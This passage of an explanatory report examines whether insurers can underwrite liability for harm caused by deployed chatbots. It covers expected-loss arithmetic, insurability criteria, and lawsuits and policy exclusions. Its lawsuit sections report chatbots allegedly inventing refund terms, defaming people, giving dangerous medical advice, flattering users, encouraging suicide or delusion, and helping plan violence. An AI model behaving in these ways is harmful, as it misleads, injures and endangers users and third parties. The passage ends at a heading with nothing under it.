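# Can insurers price the harmful behavior of deployed chatbots?

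## How liability insurance works and what is being insured

Companies use chatbots to answer customers, explain products, tutor students and provide companionship to lonely people. When a chatbot gives a false answer that costs someone money, or contributes to an injury or a death, the company behind it can face a lawsuit. Liability insurance covers lawsuits of this sort. The business pays a fixed sum in advance, and the insurer pays for its legal defense and any damages it owes to others.

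Before selling a policy, an insurer decides whether to accept the risk, at what price and on what terms. This process, called underwriting, is unusually hard for chatbots. A policy commonly runs for a year, so the insurer agrees to cover harm from future conversations, and the underlying model may change within a month. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect a policyholder's risk to shift materially between the start of a policy and its renewal, as the company alters its systems and adopts or neglects new safeguards. (The lead author works for a firm that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in this market, though this point is unlikely to help sell policies.) Insurers have faced the same problem with hacking. In *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) warned that past losses can mislead an insurer once the nature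 of the risk has changed.

### A shop's bot and a companion app

Behavioral risk is the chance of loss from what a chatbot says, or fails to say, in conversation. Insurers have other products for data breaches, such as the theft of chat logs, and for outages caused by server failures. A chatbot that is running exactly as its builders intended, and that no one has broken into, can still say something that harms a person who relies on it.

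How much harm a chatbot can cause depends on its job. A shop's customer-service chatbot has short conversations, mostly about deliveries, returns and prices. If it invents a discount, the shop loses roughly the value of the discount plus the cost of arguing about it, and the shop can check the answer against its own written policy. People use a companion app for friendship or romance, sometimes for hours a day over many months, and they confide in it. The company has no written policy to check a reply against, and failing to address something can be as harmful as saying the wrong thing, for instance when a user hints at suicide and the bot carries on with the story they were telling together. Trout and colleagues find the same range in the public record, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

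Lawmakers have also begun to separate companion chatbots from customer service bots. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and it excludes bots used only for customer service. New York's law of the same year differs slightly, because it also refers to whether the bot retains a user's history or starts conversations unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. An underwriter would want to know whether an applicant's bot counts as a companion, but that label doesn't fully capture the risk, because customers can also discuss personal problems with a shop's bot.

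A chatbot is usually the work of two companies. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the underlying model. The deployer offers the chatbot to users, often by renting a developer's model and adding its own instructions, documents and filters. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The distinction matters for pricing because an insurer can't judge a given deployment well from the model's general reputation. According to Trout and colleagues, two systems built on the same model can have radically different patterns of failure, depending on their guardrails, their instructions and where they are used.

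### What the policyholder buys

The policyholder pays a premium, and in return the insurer pays covered losses up to a limit. The limit is usually a maximum for all claims in the policy year, sometimes with lower caps for single claims or particular scenarios. The policyholder pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. The retention can be a deductible or a "self-insured retention". Under a self-insured retention, the policyholder typically runs its own defense until the retention is used up, and the retention does not count toward the limit.

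Suppose a deployer's policy has a limit of $1 million and a self-insured retention of $25,000. If a claim costs $400,000 in damages and lawyers' fees, the deployer pays $25,000 and the insurer pays $375,000. If the claim costs $3 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the deployer pays the other $2 million.

Policies also differ in which event must fall within the policy year. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens in that year, even if the claim arrives long afterwards, while a claims-made policy covers claims brought during the year. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard actuarial textbook, discusses the choice at length because medical malpractice insurers faced it. Claims-made cover shortens the time between selling a policy and settling its claims, so the insurer doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. This makes it attractive for chatbots, since any forecast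 of them three years out would be poor.

### From expected loss to premium

The starting point for a premium is the expected loss, meaning the average the insurer would pay if it could run the same year many times over:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity

Exposure is the amount of activity that can produce claims. The actuarial text *Principles of Ratemaking* defines it as the basic rating unit underlying a premium, such as one car for one year in car insurance. Frequency is the expected number of claims per unit of exposure. Severity is the average cost of a claim, which here includes legal defense. In Werner and Modlin's example, 7,500 claims produced $18.75 million of losses, so the severity is $2,500.

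For a chatbot the natural unit is the conversation. The figures below are invented, to show how differently the two deployments behave.

| | Shop's bot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations a year) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Frequency (claims per million conversations) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Severity | $3,000 | $5 million |
| Expected claims a year | 4 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss a year | $12,000 | $500,000 |
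| Expected loss per conversation | 0.6 cents | 25 cents |

The last row shows the pure premium, which is losses divided by exposures. The shop produces forty times as many claims as the companion app but about a fortieth of the cost. Its claim rate is also much easier to estimate, since an insurer that covers a few dozen such shops sees over a hundred claims a year. On these figures, the companion app produces one claim a decade, so about 90% of years would have no claims. If the true frequency were three times as high, about 74% of years would still have none, so a year without claims is weak evidence that the app is safe.

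Even choosing the unit of exposure takes some judgment, because an hour of intimate talk and a question about parcel tracking both count as one conversation. Insurers often use a company's size or revenue instead. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude and would rather meter usage directly, for example by the volume of text a system processes.

A policy limit reduces the insurer's expected loss by capping what it pays. If the companion app's policy has a $1 million limit, each $5 million claim costs the insurer only $1 million, and its expected loss falls from $500,000 to $100,000. The deployer pays the remaining $4 million of each claim. Biener and colleagues observed cyber insurers combining low limits with high deductibles because they knew so little about average losses. They judged the resulting policies to be of little value to the companies' risk managers.

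An insurer must charge more than the expected loss, and the extra is called the loading. Part of the loading is simple arithmetic, set out in a training handout from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014), the professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance. The insurer adds the fixed expense per unit of exposure to the pure premium, which includes the cost of handling claims. It then divides the total by one minus the shares of premium that go to variable expenses and to profit. For the shop, with a pure premium of $12,000, fixed expenses of $2,000, 15% for variable expenses such as commission and 5% for profit, the premium is ($12,000 + $2,000) ÷ 0.80, or $17,500.

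The other part of the loading covers uncertainty, which Biener and colleagues divide into two kinds. Process risk is the chance that claims exceed a correct estimate, as when an insurer expects four claims in a year and gets seven. Parameter risk is the chance that the estimate itself is wrong. Parameter risk is surely the larger worry for chatbots, and pooling more policies, the standard remedy for process risk, does not reduce it.

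### Why pooling works

Insurers make losses more predictable by pooling them. If an insurer covers *n* similar policyholders whose losses are independent, the expected loss per policy stays the same as *n* grows, but the standard deviation of the average loss (a measure of its spread) shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This effect, an instance of the law of large numbers, is why an insurer can bear a risk more cheaply than the business that brings it.

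If the invented shop's claims arrive independently and each cost $3,000, the standard deviation of its yearly loss is $6,000, half the expected loss. With 100 such shops, the standard deviation drops to 5% of the expected total, and a small safety loading is enough. For one companion app, the standard deviation is about $1.6 million, more than three times the expected loss. For a pool of 100 apps, it would still be 32% of the expected total, and an insurer may struggle to find 100 companion apps worth covering.

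All of this assumes that claims are independent and that the insurer has estimated the expected loss correctly. If claims are twice as frequent as the insurer believed, a pool of 10,000 shops will consistently produce about double the predicted loss.

### Who does what

A deployer rarely deals with an insurer directly. A broker acts for the deployer, gathers information about its business and takes it to insurers that might offer cover. The insurer signs the contract, collects the premium and pays successful claims. It sets aside reserves for the claims it expects and holds more capital for years when claims are higher than expected. A reinsurer takes on part of the insurer's risk, either for a whole class of policies or for a single large policy.

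In new lines of business, insurers often rely on a managing general agent, a separate firm with specialist knowledge that the insurer lacks. The agent underwrites on the insurer's behalf, which means it can set terms, commit the insurer to a policy and sometimes handle claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that such agents dominate the sale of policies that expressly cover AI harms. The firm that assesses the chatbot is therefore often not the one whose capital is at stake, so the insurer and its reinsurers need some way to check the agent's judgment. They would ordinarily use claims experience, but the survey found no product with a published record of how its claims had developed.

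### When a risk is insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones, and researchers have since applied them to many new hazards. Leung and colleagues condense the criteria into six conditions, each of which is somewhat harder to meet for chatbots.

1. Losses happen by chance. A flawed model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a certain question, so chance may decide little more than who asks.
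2. The insurer can assess probability and severity. This is the weakest point today, since claims are few and models change faster than claims arrive.
3. Losses are independent of one another. Shops with nothing else in common may rent the same model.
4. The maximum loss has a bound. A limit provides one for each policy, but the total across policyholders who share a model can still outgrow the insurer's capital.
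5. The premium suits both sides. Uncertainty raises the loading, and small deployers feel it first.
6. The loss does not come from intentional acts or moral hazard. The deployer controls the chatbot's instructions and filters, and can loosen them after buying the policy.

Analysts disagree about how serious these strains are. Leung and colleagues score hallucination, which is when a model presents false statements as fact, as substantially meeting all six. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, is more pessimistic about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Its shorter summary (Geneva Association, 2026) identifies maximum losses, average losses and unequal information as the worst problems. The assessments differ partly because the think tank's also covers malicious code and deepfake fraud, which have little to do with a chatbot's conversation.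 The think tank also acknowledges that such ratings are subjective.

The favorable score for hallucination still looks too generous. It rests partly on the fact that several insurers already quote a price for the peril, but this shows only that a market exists, since the same survey found no claims data to judge those prices. It also rests on hallucinations often being independent from one deployment to the next. Leung and colleagues score the failure of a shared model separately, and it does not meet the conditions of independence, bounded loss and affordability. But a faulty update that makes a thousand shops' bots misstate their return policies is both a hallucination and a shared-model failure. A single shop on an ordinary day does seem able to meet all six conditions. The companion app has trouble with the second condition even without a shared-model failure.

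Surveys of buyers provide some evidence on affordability. In the Geneva Association's survey of businesses in six countries, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI risks, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said so. The association found this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advised caution, which seems right because respondents did not have to buy the insurance.

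Other checklists add a condition to these six. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a guide for American insurance regulators, which says that losses should be definite as to time, place, amount and cause. A discount invented by a chatbot easily meets this condition, because the transcript is dated and the order has a price. Harm that builds up over eight months of conversation has no obvious date, and the parties will argue over how much of it the chatbot caused.

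The condensed list of six criteria also omits part of Berliner's original. Biener and colleagues use a version with nine criteria, one of which is unequal information between insurer and policyholder. That criterion covers both moral hazard and adverse selection, but the condensed list includes only moral hazard by name.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If the insurer charges every deployer the same price, based on average risk, careful deployers find the cover too expensive and don't buy it. The remaining customers then cost the insurer more than the average it charged for.

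Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Even a deployer that was a good risk when it bought the policy can become less careful afterwards.

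## Which chatbot harms become claims, and against whom

An underwriter assessing a chatbot has to list the things it might say that could lead to a claim. Most bad answers never do, because someone has to suffer a loss, notice it, and find a legal theory under which a company that can pay is liable. The table sorts the main kinds of harmful behavior by the theory plaintiffs usually rely on and the company they usually sue.

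| Behavior | Usual legal theory | Likely defendant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about the company's own terms | Negligent misrepresentation | Deployer | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: customer won, 2024 |
| False statements about a person or business | Defamation | Whoever publishes the answer | *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: back in state court |
| Bad medical, legal or financial advice | Negligence, product liability, unlicensed practice | Developer or deployer; sometimes the professional who relied on it | Epilepsy death suit against OpenAI: filed |
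| Encouragement of self-harm or delusion | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Company offering the chatbot, sometimes its backers | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*: settlement agreed; *Raine v. OpenAI*: coordinated with other suits |
| Encouragement of violence | Negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death | Company offering the chatbot | Florida State University shooting suit: OpenAI seeks dismissal |
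| Sexual content with minors | Product liability, consumer protection | Companion-app company and its backers | Suits against Character.AI and Google, filed 2025 |
| Disclosure of private data | Privacy law | Whoever holds the transcripts | Suit over transcripts and advertising: plaintiff withdrew it |

The claims in the first row are against deployers. In the other rows, plaintiffs have mostly sued companies that both train a model and offer it to the public, such as OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. There is therefore very little case law on shops or clinics that use another company's model.

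### Invented terms and false accusations

The best-known claim over a chatbot's misstatement of its company's own terms led to an award of only C$812.02, including interest and fees. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the reply linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

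That decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to almost any shop with a chatbot on its website. The claim was also nearly ideal for an insurer, because Moffatt had a screenshot and the loss was the difference between two fares. The award was probably less than a lawyer would charge for a first letter in reply.

Defamation can cost far more. Late in 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. These raise the same legal problem as chatbots, though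 they are not quite conversations.

The damages claimed in that case grew quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter from March 2025 that put the plaintiff's damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June the plaintiff's estimate was $110 million to $210 million. One canceled contract in the complaint was worth $150,000. No court has adopted the plaintiff's figures. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed a filing deadline, which has no bearing on the merits of the claim.

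Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a defamation suit against OpenAI over a legal complaint involving him that ChatGPT had invented. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) described OpenAI's defense, which was that the journalist who received the answer knew it was false and that the terms of use warned of such errors. A Georgia judge let the case proceed at first but granted judgment to OpenAI in May 2025 (Thyagarajan, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The journalist had not believed the answer, and Walters could show no loss. Wolf River, by contrast, says it lost customers who believed what they read.

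American defamation law requires more of public figures, who must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Even so, in July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue claims that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new legal questions for later. Starbuck had dropped a similar case against Meta.

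A Munich court also ruled against Google after AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams, a ruling that Google disputes (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). According to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, the publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, and Google did not correct the summaries. A company that ignores such a letter can no longer use its best excuse, that it did not know about the false statements.

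### Advice, delusion and death

Most lawsuits over chatbots' bad advice have concerned health. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's claim that the chatbot's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Lawyers who relied on a chatbot have sometimes had to pay for its errors themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

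The suicide cases matter most for severity. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become obsessed with the company's chatbots and had told them of his suicidal thoughts. A judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025. According to Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, these included claims against Google, which she accused of giving the startup significant assistance while knowing the dangers.

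The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit with 90 days for the parties to finalize the deal or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury heard the case, and an agreement to settle is not a finding that the chatbot caused a death. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) notes that none of the court documents gave the terms. The settlement amounts would have given underwriters some of the first real evidence of what such a claim costs.

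The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases from four counties, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge was in place. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and the Raine family opposed it. By August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. The proceeding has produced no known verdict.

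In October 2026, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers sued over the death of Mathias Habib, 15, and on behalf of two adults who say that months of chatbot conversations drove them into psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects these suits to join the coordinated proceeding. The adults' cases matter to underwriters because psychiatric treatment and lost earnings can lead to a large claim even when the plaintiff survives.

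The injured person need not have used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the deaths have led to separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the state case concerns her killing and the federal case concerns his suicide. A judge refused in April 2026 to put the federal case on hold. One user's conversations have therefore led to two claims, each with its own legal bills.

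A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is also suing OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be weaker if someone had already warned the company. In another case, a woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and a San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An order like this can create legal costs for a deployer even if it never owes damages.

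Claims over sexual content and private data have produced fewer rulings. Three complaints in September 2025 accused Character.AI and Google of psychologically abusing teenagers, and one alleged that the product's design would "abuse and molest children", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Another plaintiff accused Perplexity, Meta and Google of disclosing chatbot transcripts for targeted advertising but then withdrew the suit, according to Batt's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). That suit concerned a business practice rather than a theft, so it falls between behavioral risk and an ordinary data breach.

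### When a state sues

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have much of their text in common. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The harmful behavior the states cite includes encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and giving poor tax advice. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Part of the complaints covers a separate risk, that of AI agents committing computer crimes.

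Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, a companion app, as the first by a state over a chatbot. The claims in all three suits are still allegations.

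State lawsuits change which harms an underwriter has to consider because they avoid the hardest part of a private case. A family has to connect a particular conversation to a particular death, while a state suing over deceptive marketing generally has to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. A deployer that advertises its chatbot as "safe for teens" therefore takes on a risk that depends little on how often the chatbot misbehaves.

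### What decides whether the company is liable

If a chatbot counts as a product, an injured person can bring a strict product liability claim, which requires proof that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Product status also allows claims over missing warnings and, in some cases, punitive damages, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software and therefore not a product, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

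The judge treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from its design, not from the ideas or expression in its conversations. The ruling was also an early one by a trial court, and because the case settled, no appeal court will review it. Plaintiffs have since focused their complaints on design choices. The petition to coordinate the California cases, for example, challenges persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. These features are also much of what customers of companion apps pay for.

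Causation is harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions, such as when the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide. OpenAI answered the Raine family that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of it. The lawyers for Mathias Habib's family seem to have anticipated this defense, since they stress that he had no history of mental illness.

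Chat transcripts help both plaintiffs and defendants. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the affectionate farewell a chatbot sent in reply to the final messages of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. A jury that read it might give little weight to earlier messages offering a crisis line. The same doubt about causation can therefore lead to a dismissal or an expensive settlement, so an underwriter can't assume that it makes claims cheap.

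Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from most lawsuits over its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer can't easily argue that someone else provided them. A deployer has a slightly better argument, because it can say that the developer's model provided the words, though the deployer's own instructions and documents will often have shaped them. Courts have also limited the protection when plaintiffs challenge a service's design. In November 2025, a California judge refused to let social media companies use Section 230 to avoid trial over harm to young users (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

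The First Amendment is a separate defense. The plaintiff in the Florida State case has told the court that free speech cannot protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts treated chatbot output as protected speech, many claims over what a chatbot said would fail, and claims over its design would become even more important.

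California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, gives injured people a more direct route. Among other duties, operators must maintain a protocol for suicidal content and remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Suppose an app's break reminder fails for 5,000 of these minors. If each could show an injury and a court counted one violation apiece, the $1,000 minimums would total $5 million before fees, as much as the single death claim in the earlier companion-app example. Defendants would fight hard over what counts as an injury.

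The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A deployer that puts its own name on a chatbot can count as the manufacturer, and the developer can be liable for a defective component.

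The directive covers only some chatbot harms. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and it doesn't cover defamation. It also excludes information as such. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's top court held that bad health advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Deployers will surely argue that a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper column than like faulty software. Member states had to write the directive into national law by the same December date, so an underwriter has to check each country's version, including whether it keeps the defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

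### How contracts divide the loss

A deployer that loses a lawsuit can usually recover little from the developer under their contract. Developers commonly supply their models "as is" and make the customer responsible for checking output. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, have limited its liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example pays a developer $6,000 a year for its 2 million conversations. If a faulty model update leads to $100,000 in claims, a cap of this kind limits the shop's recovery to $6,000, and the shop must show that the developer broke the contract to recover anything. A companion app paying $200,000 a year would recover at most 4% of a $5 million claim.

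Developers offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain lawsuits. The standard ones mostly concern copyright and other intellectual property, so they help if a chatbot reproduces a protected text but not if it gives dangerous advice. Some terms also require the deployer to cover the developer for claims arising from the deployer's application. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but small deployers generally take the standard contract, and an underwriter should expect them to bear most of the loss.

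None of this binds injured people who haven't agreed to it. Someone a chatbot defames, for example, can sue the developer, the deployer or both. Disclaimers to users help more, but not reliably. OpenAI's defense against Walters relied partly on its warnings about errors, but Air Canada was held liable even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The EU directive bars companies from contracting out of their liability to injured people.

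Plaintiffs may blame a chatbot's developer even when another organization provided the device on which it was used. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google after she had talked about suicide with its AI tools for months on a school-issued laptop. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports the allegation that Google exposed students to the technology without fair warning to parents and administrators. Plaintiffs may instead sue the deployer if they cannot readily sue the developer or if the deployer's own instructions caused the harm.

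### The gap between harm and claim

By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI, seven of them involving suicide, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them presumably came to no harm through the chatbot, and some may have been helped. But 1.2 million is so much larger than ten that the number of lawsuits can't be a good count of the people harmed.

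People have ordinary reasons not to sue. A customer who loses $40 on a discount the chatbot invented complains or gives up. Someone recovering from a delusion may not want a court to read the transcripts, and a family may never learn that the transcripts exist. In the North Carolina case, the girl had been writing to the chatbot for months before her school told her parents. Lawyers who work for a share of the award also turn down cases that are small or hard to prove.

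Medicine offers a rough comparison because researchers can check hospital records. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) examined the records of about 30,000 patients in New York hospitals and found that only about 1.5% of those injured by negligence filed a claim. Chatbot users could well sue at an even lower rate, because they often have no bill, no diagnosis and no professional to blame.

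The share of harms that become claims can also rise quickly even if the chatbot doesn't change. The coordinated California cases let plaintiffs share evidence and expert witnesses, which makes the next lawsuit cheaper to bring. Each publicized case prompts other families to look through old chat logs. An insurer that projected its claims from 2024, when the first wrongful-death suit had just been filed, would have been badly wrong by 2026, even if it had forecast the models' behavior perfectly.

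Insurers may be unable to pay some of the largest demands. Many places forbid or restrict insurance against fines, on the view that the company at fault should bear the penalty itself. California's insurance code, for instance, bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the state attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Rules differ from state to state. A settlement with an attorney general can also combine penalties with compensation for consumers, and whether each part is insurable may depend on how the parties label it.

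## What existing policies cover, exclude or leave unclear

A deployer sued over its chatbot will usually claim first under its existing policies. Insurers designed most of these before businesses used chatbots to serve customers, so a claim can fit several of them badly.

Suppose a small financial planning firm has a chatbot on its website. A 52-year-old client asks whether she can take $300,000 out of her retirement account without a penalty, and the chatbot wrongly tells her she can. She withdraws the money, owes an additional 10% tax of $30,000, and sues the firm for negligent advice. The firm has four liability policies.

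| Policy | What it normally covers | The bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, damage to physical property, and listed wrongs such as defamation | Almost certainly outside, since the client lost only money |
| Professional liability | Careless mistakes in the firm's professional services | Probably inside, unless the policy excludes AI |
| Cyber | Break-ins, stolen data and the claims that follow | Probably outside, since nobody broke in |
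| Media liability | Defamation, copyright and privacy claims over published content | Doubtful |

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, is the most obvious policy for this claim, but the insurer could still contest it. Many policies cover services the firm performs for a fee, and the bot gave a free answer on a public page. The policy may also describe the firm's services as investment planning, while the client asked about tax. Under the media policy, the parties could dispute whether a private reply to one person counts as publishing.

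Other chatbot claims can fall under more than one type of policy. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a privacy claim over biometric technology might trigger cyber, technology errors and omissions, or general liability cover. Each insurer then has a reason to argue that another should pay.

If none of the firm's policies mentions AI, any cover it has is silent cover. This can be valuable because American courts generally read unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it, and an insurer with a duty to defend must usually pay for lawyers if the lawsuit might fall within the policy. In a $30,000 dispute, legal fees may well exceed the damages. But the firm can't count on silent cover, and the insurer hasn't charged for it.

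Insurers have dealt with unclear coverage before. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, businesses claimed for hacking losses under ordinary property policies. The Lloyd's insurance market then required its members to state whether their property policies covered such losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern unfolding faster with AI. The move to explicit wording is still far from complete, since a September headline on Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) described most insurers as silent on AI.

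### The general liability exclusions

Most American general liability policies build on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or amendments to a policy, that exclude generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints their wording, which is very short:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.
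- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

The endorsements make no difference to the financial planner, because general liability insurance would not have paid for its client's loss anyway. They also make no difference when a chatbot invents a refund policy. They matter for deaths and defamation, the subjects of the largest chatbot claims so far. The maker of a companion app loses general liability cover for a user's suicide if its policy includes CG 40 47. If the policy includes CG 40 48 instead, the maker loses cover only for claims such as defamation.

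The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition includes nearly every modern chatbot, but probably not one that only picks from scripted replies. It makes no exception for a deployer that rents its model from someone else.

PropertyCasualty360 describes the endorsements as clarifying that general liability policies were never meant to cover AI harms, but also as likely to reduce cover in most cases. Policyholders will surely argue that if an insurer needed a new exclusion in 2026, its 2025 policy must have covered the harm. The older policies will matter for years, because many general liability policies are occurrence policies. If a chatbot contributed to a death in 2025, the family's claim in 2027 would still go to the 2025 policy, whatever exclusion the insurer added at renewal.

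### How far "arising out of" reaches

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read as requiring only a loose causal connection. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that one of them, CG 40 47, may apply even when AI was only one contributing factor.

Suppose a shop's employee asks a chatbot how to install a heater, checks the answer, corrects two steps and emails the result to a customer, who follows the instructions and gets burned. Read broadly, an exclusion for injuries arising out of generative AI would apply, because the email began as a chatbot's answer. The shop would reply that its employee gave the instructions and that courts read exclusions narrowly. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the case could depend on the shop's records of who wrote what.

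Courts have not settled how broadly the new exclusions apply. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports a warning from policyholders' lawyers that a broad reading could make some companies' cover illusory. That seems a real danger for a company whose only product is a chatbot, since almost any claim against it would arise out of generative AI.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

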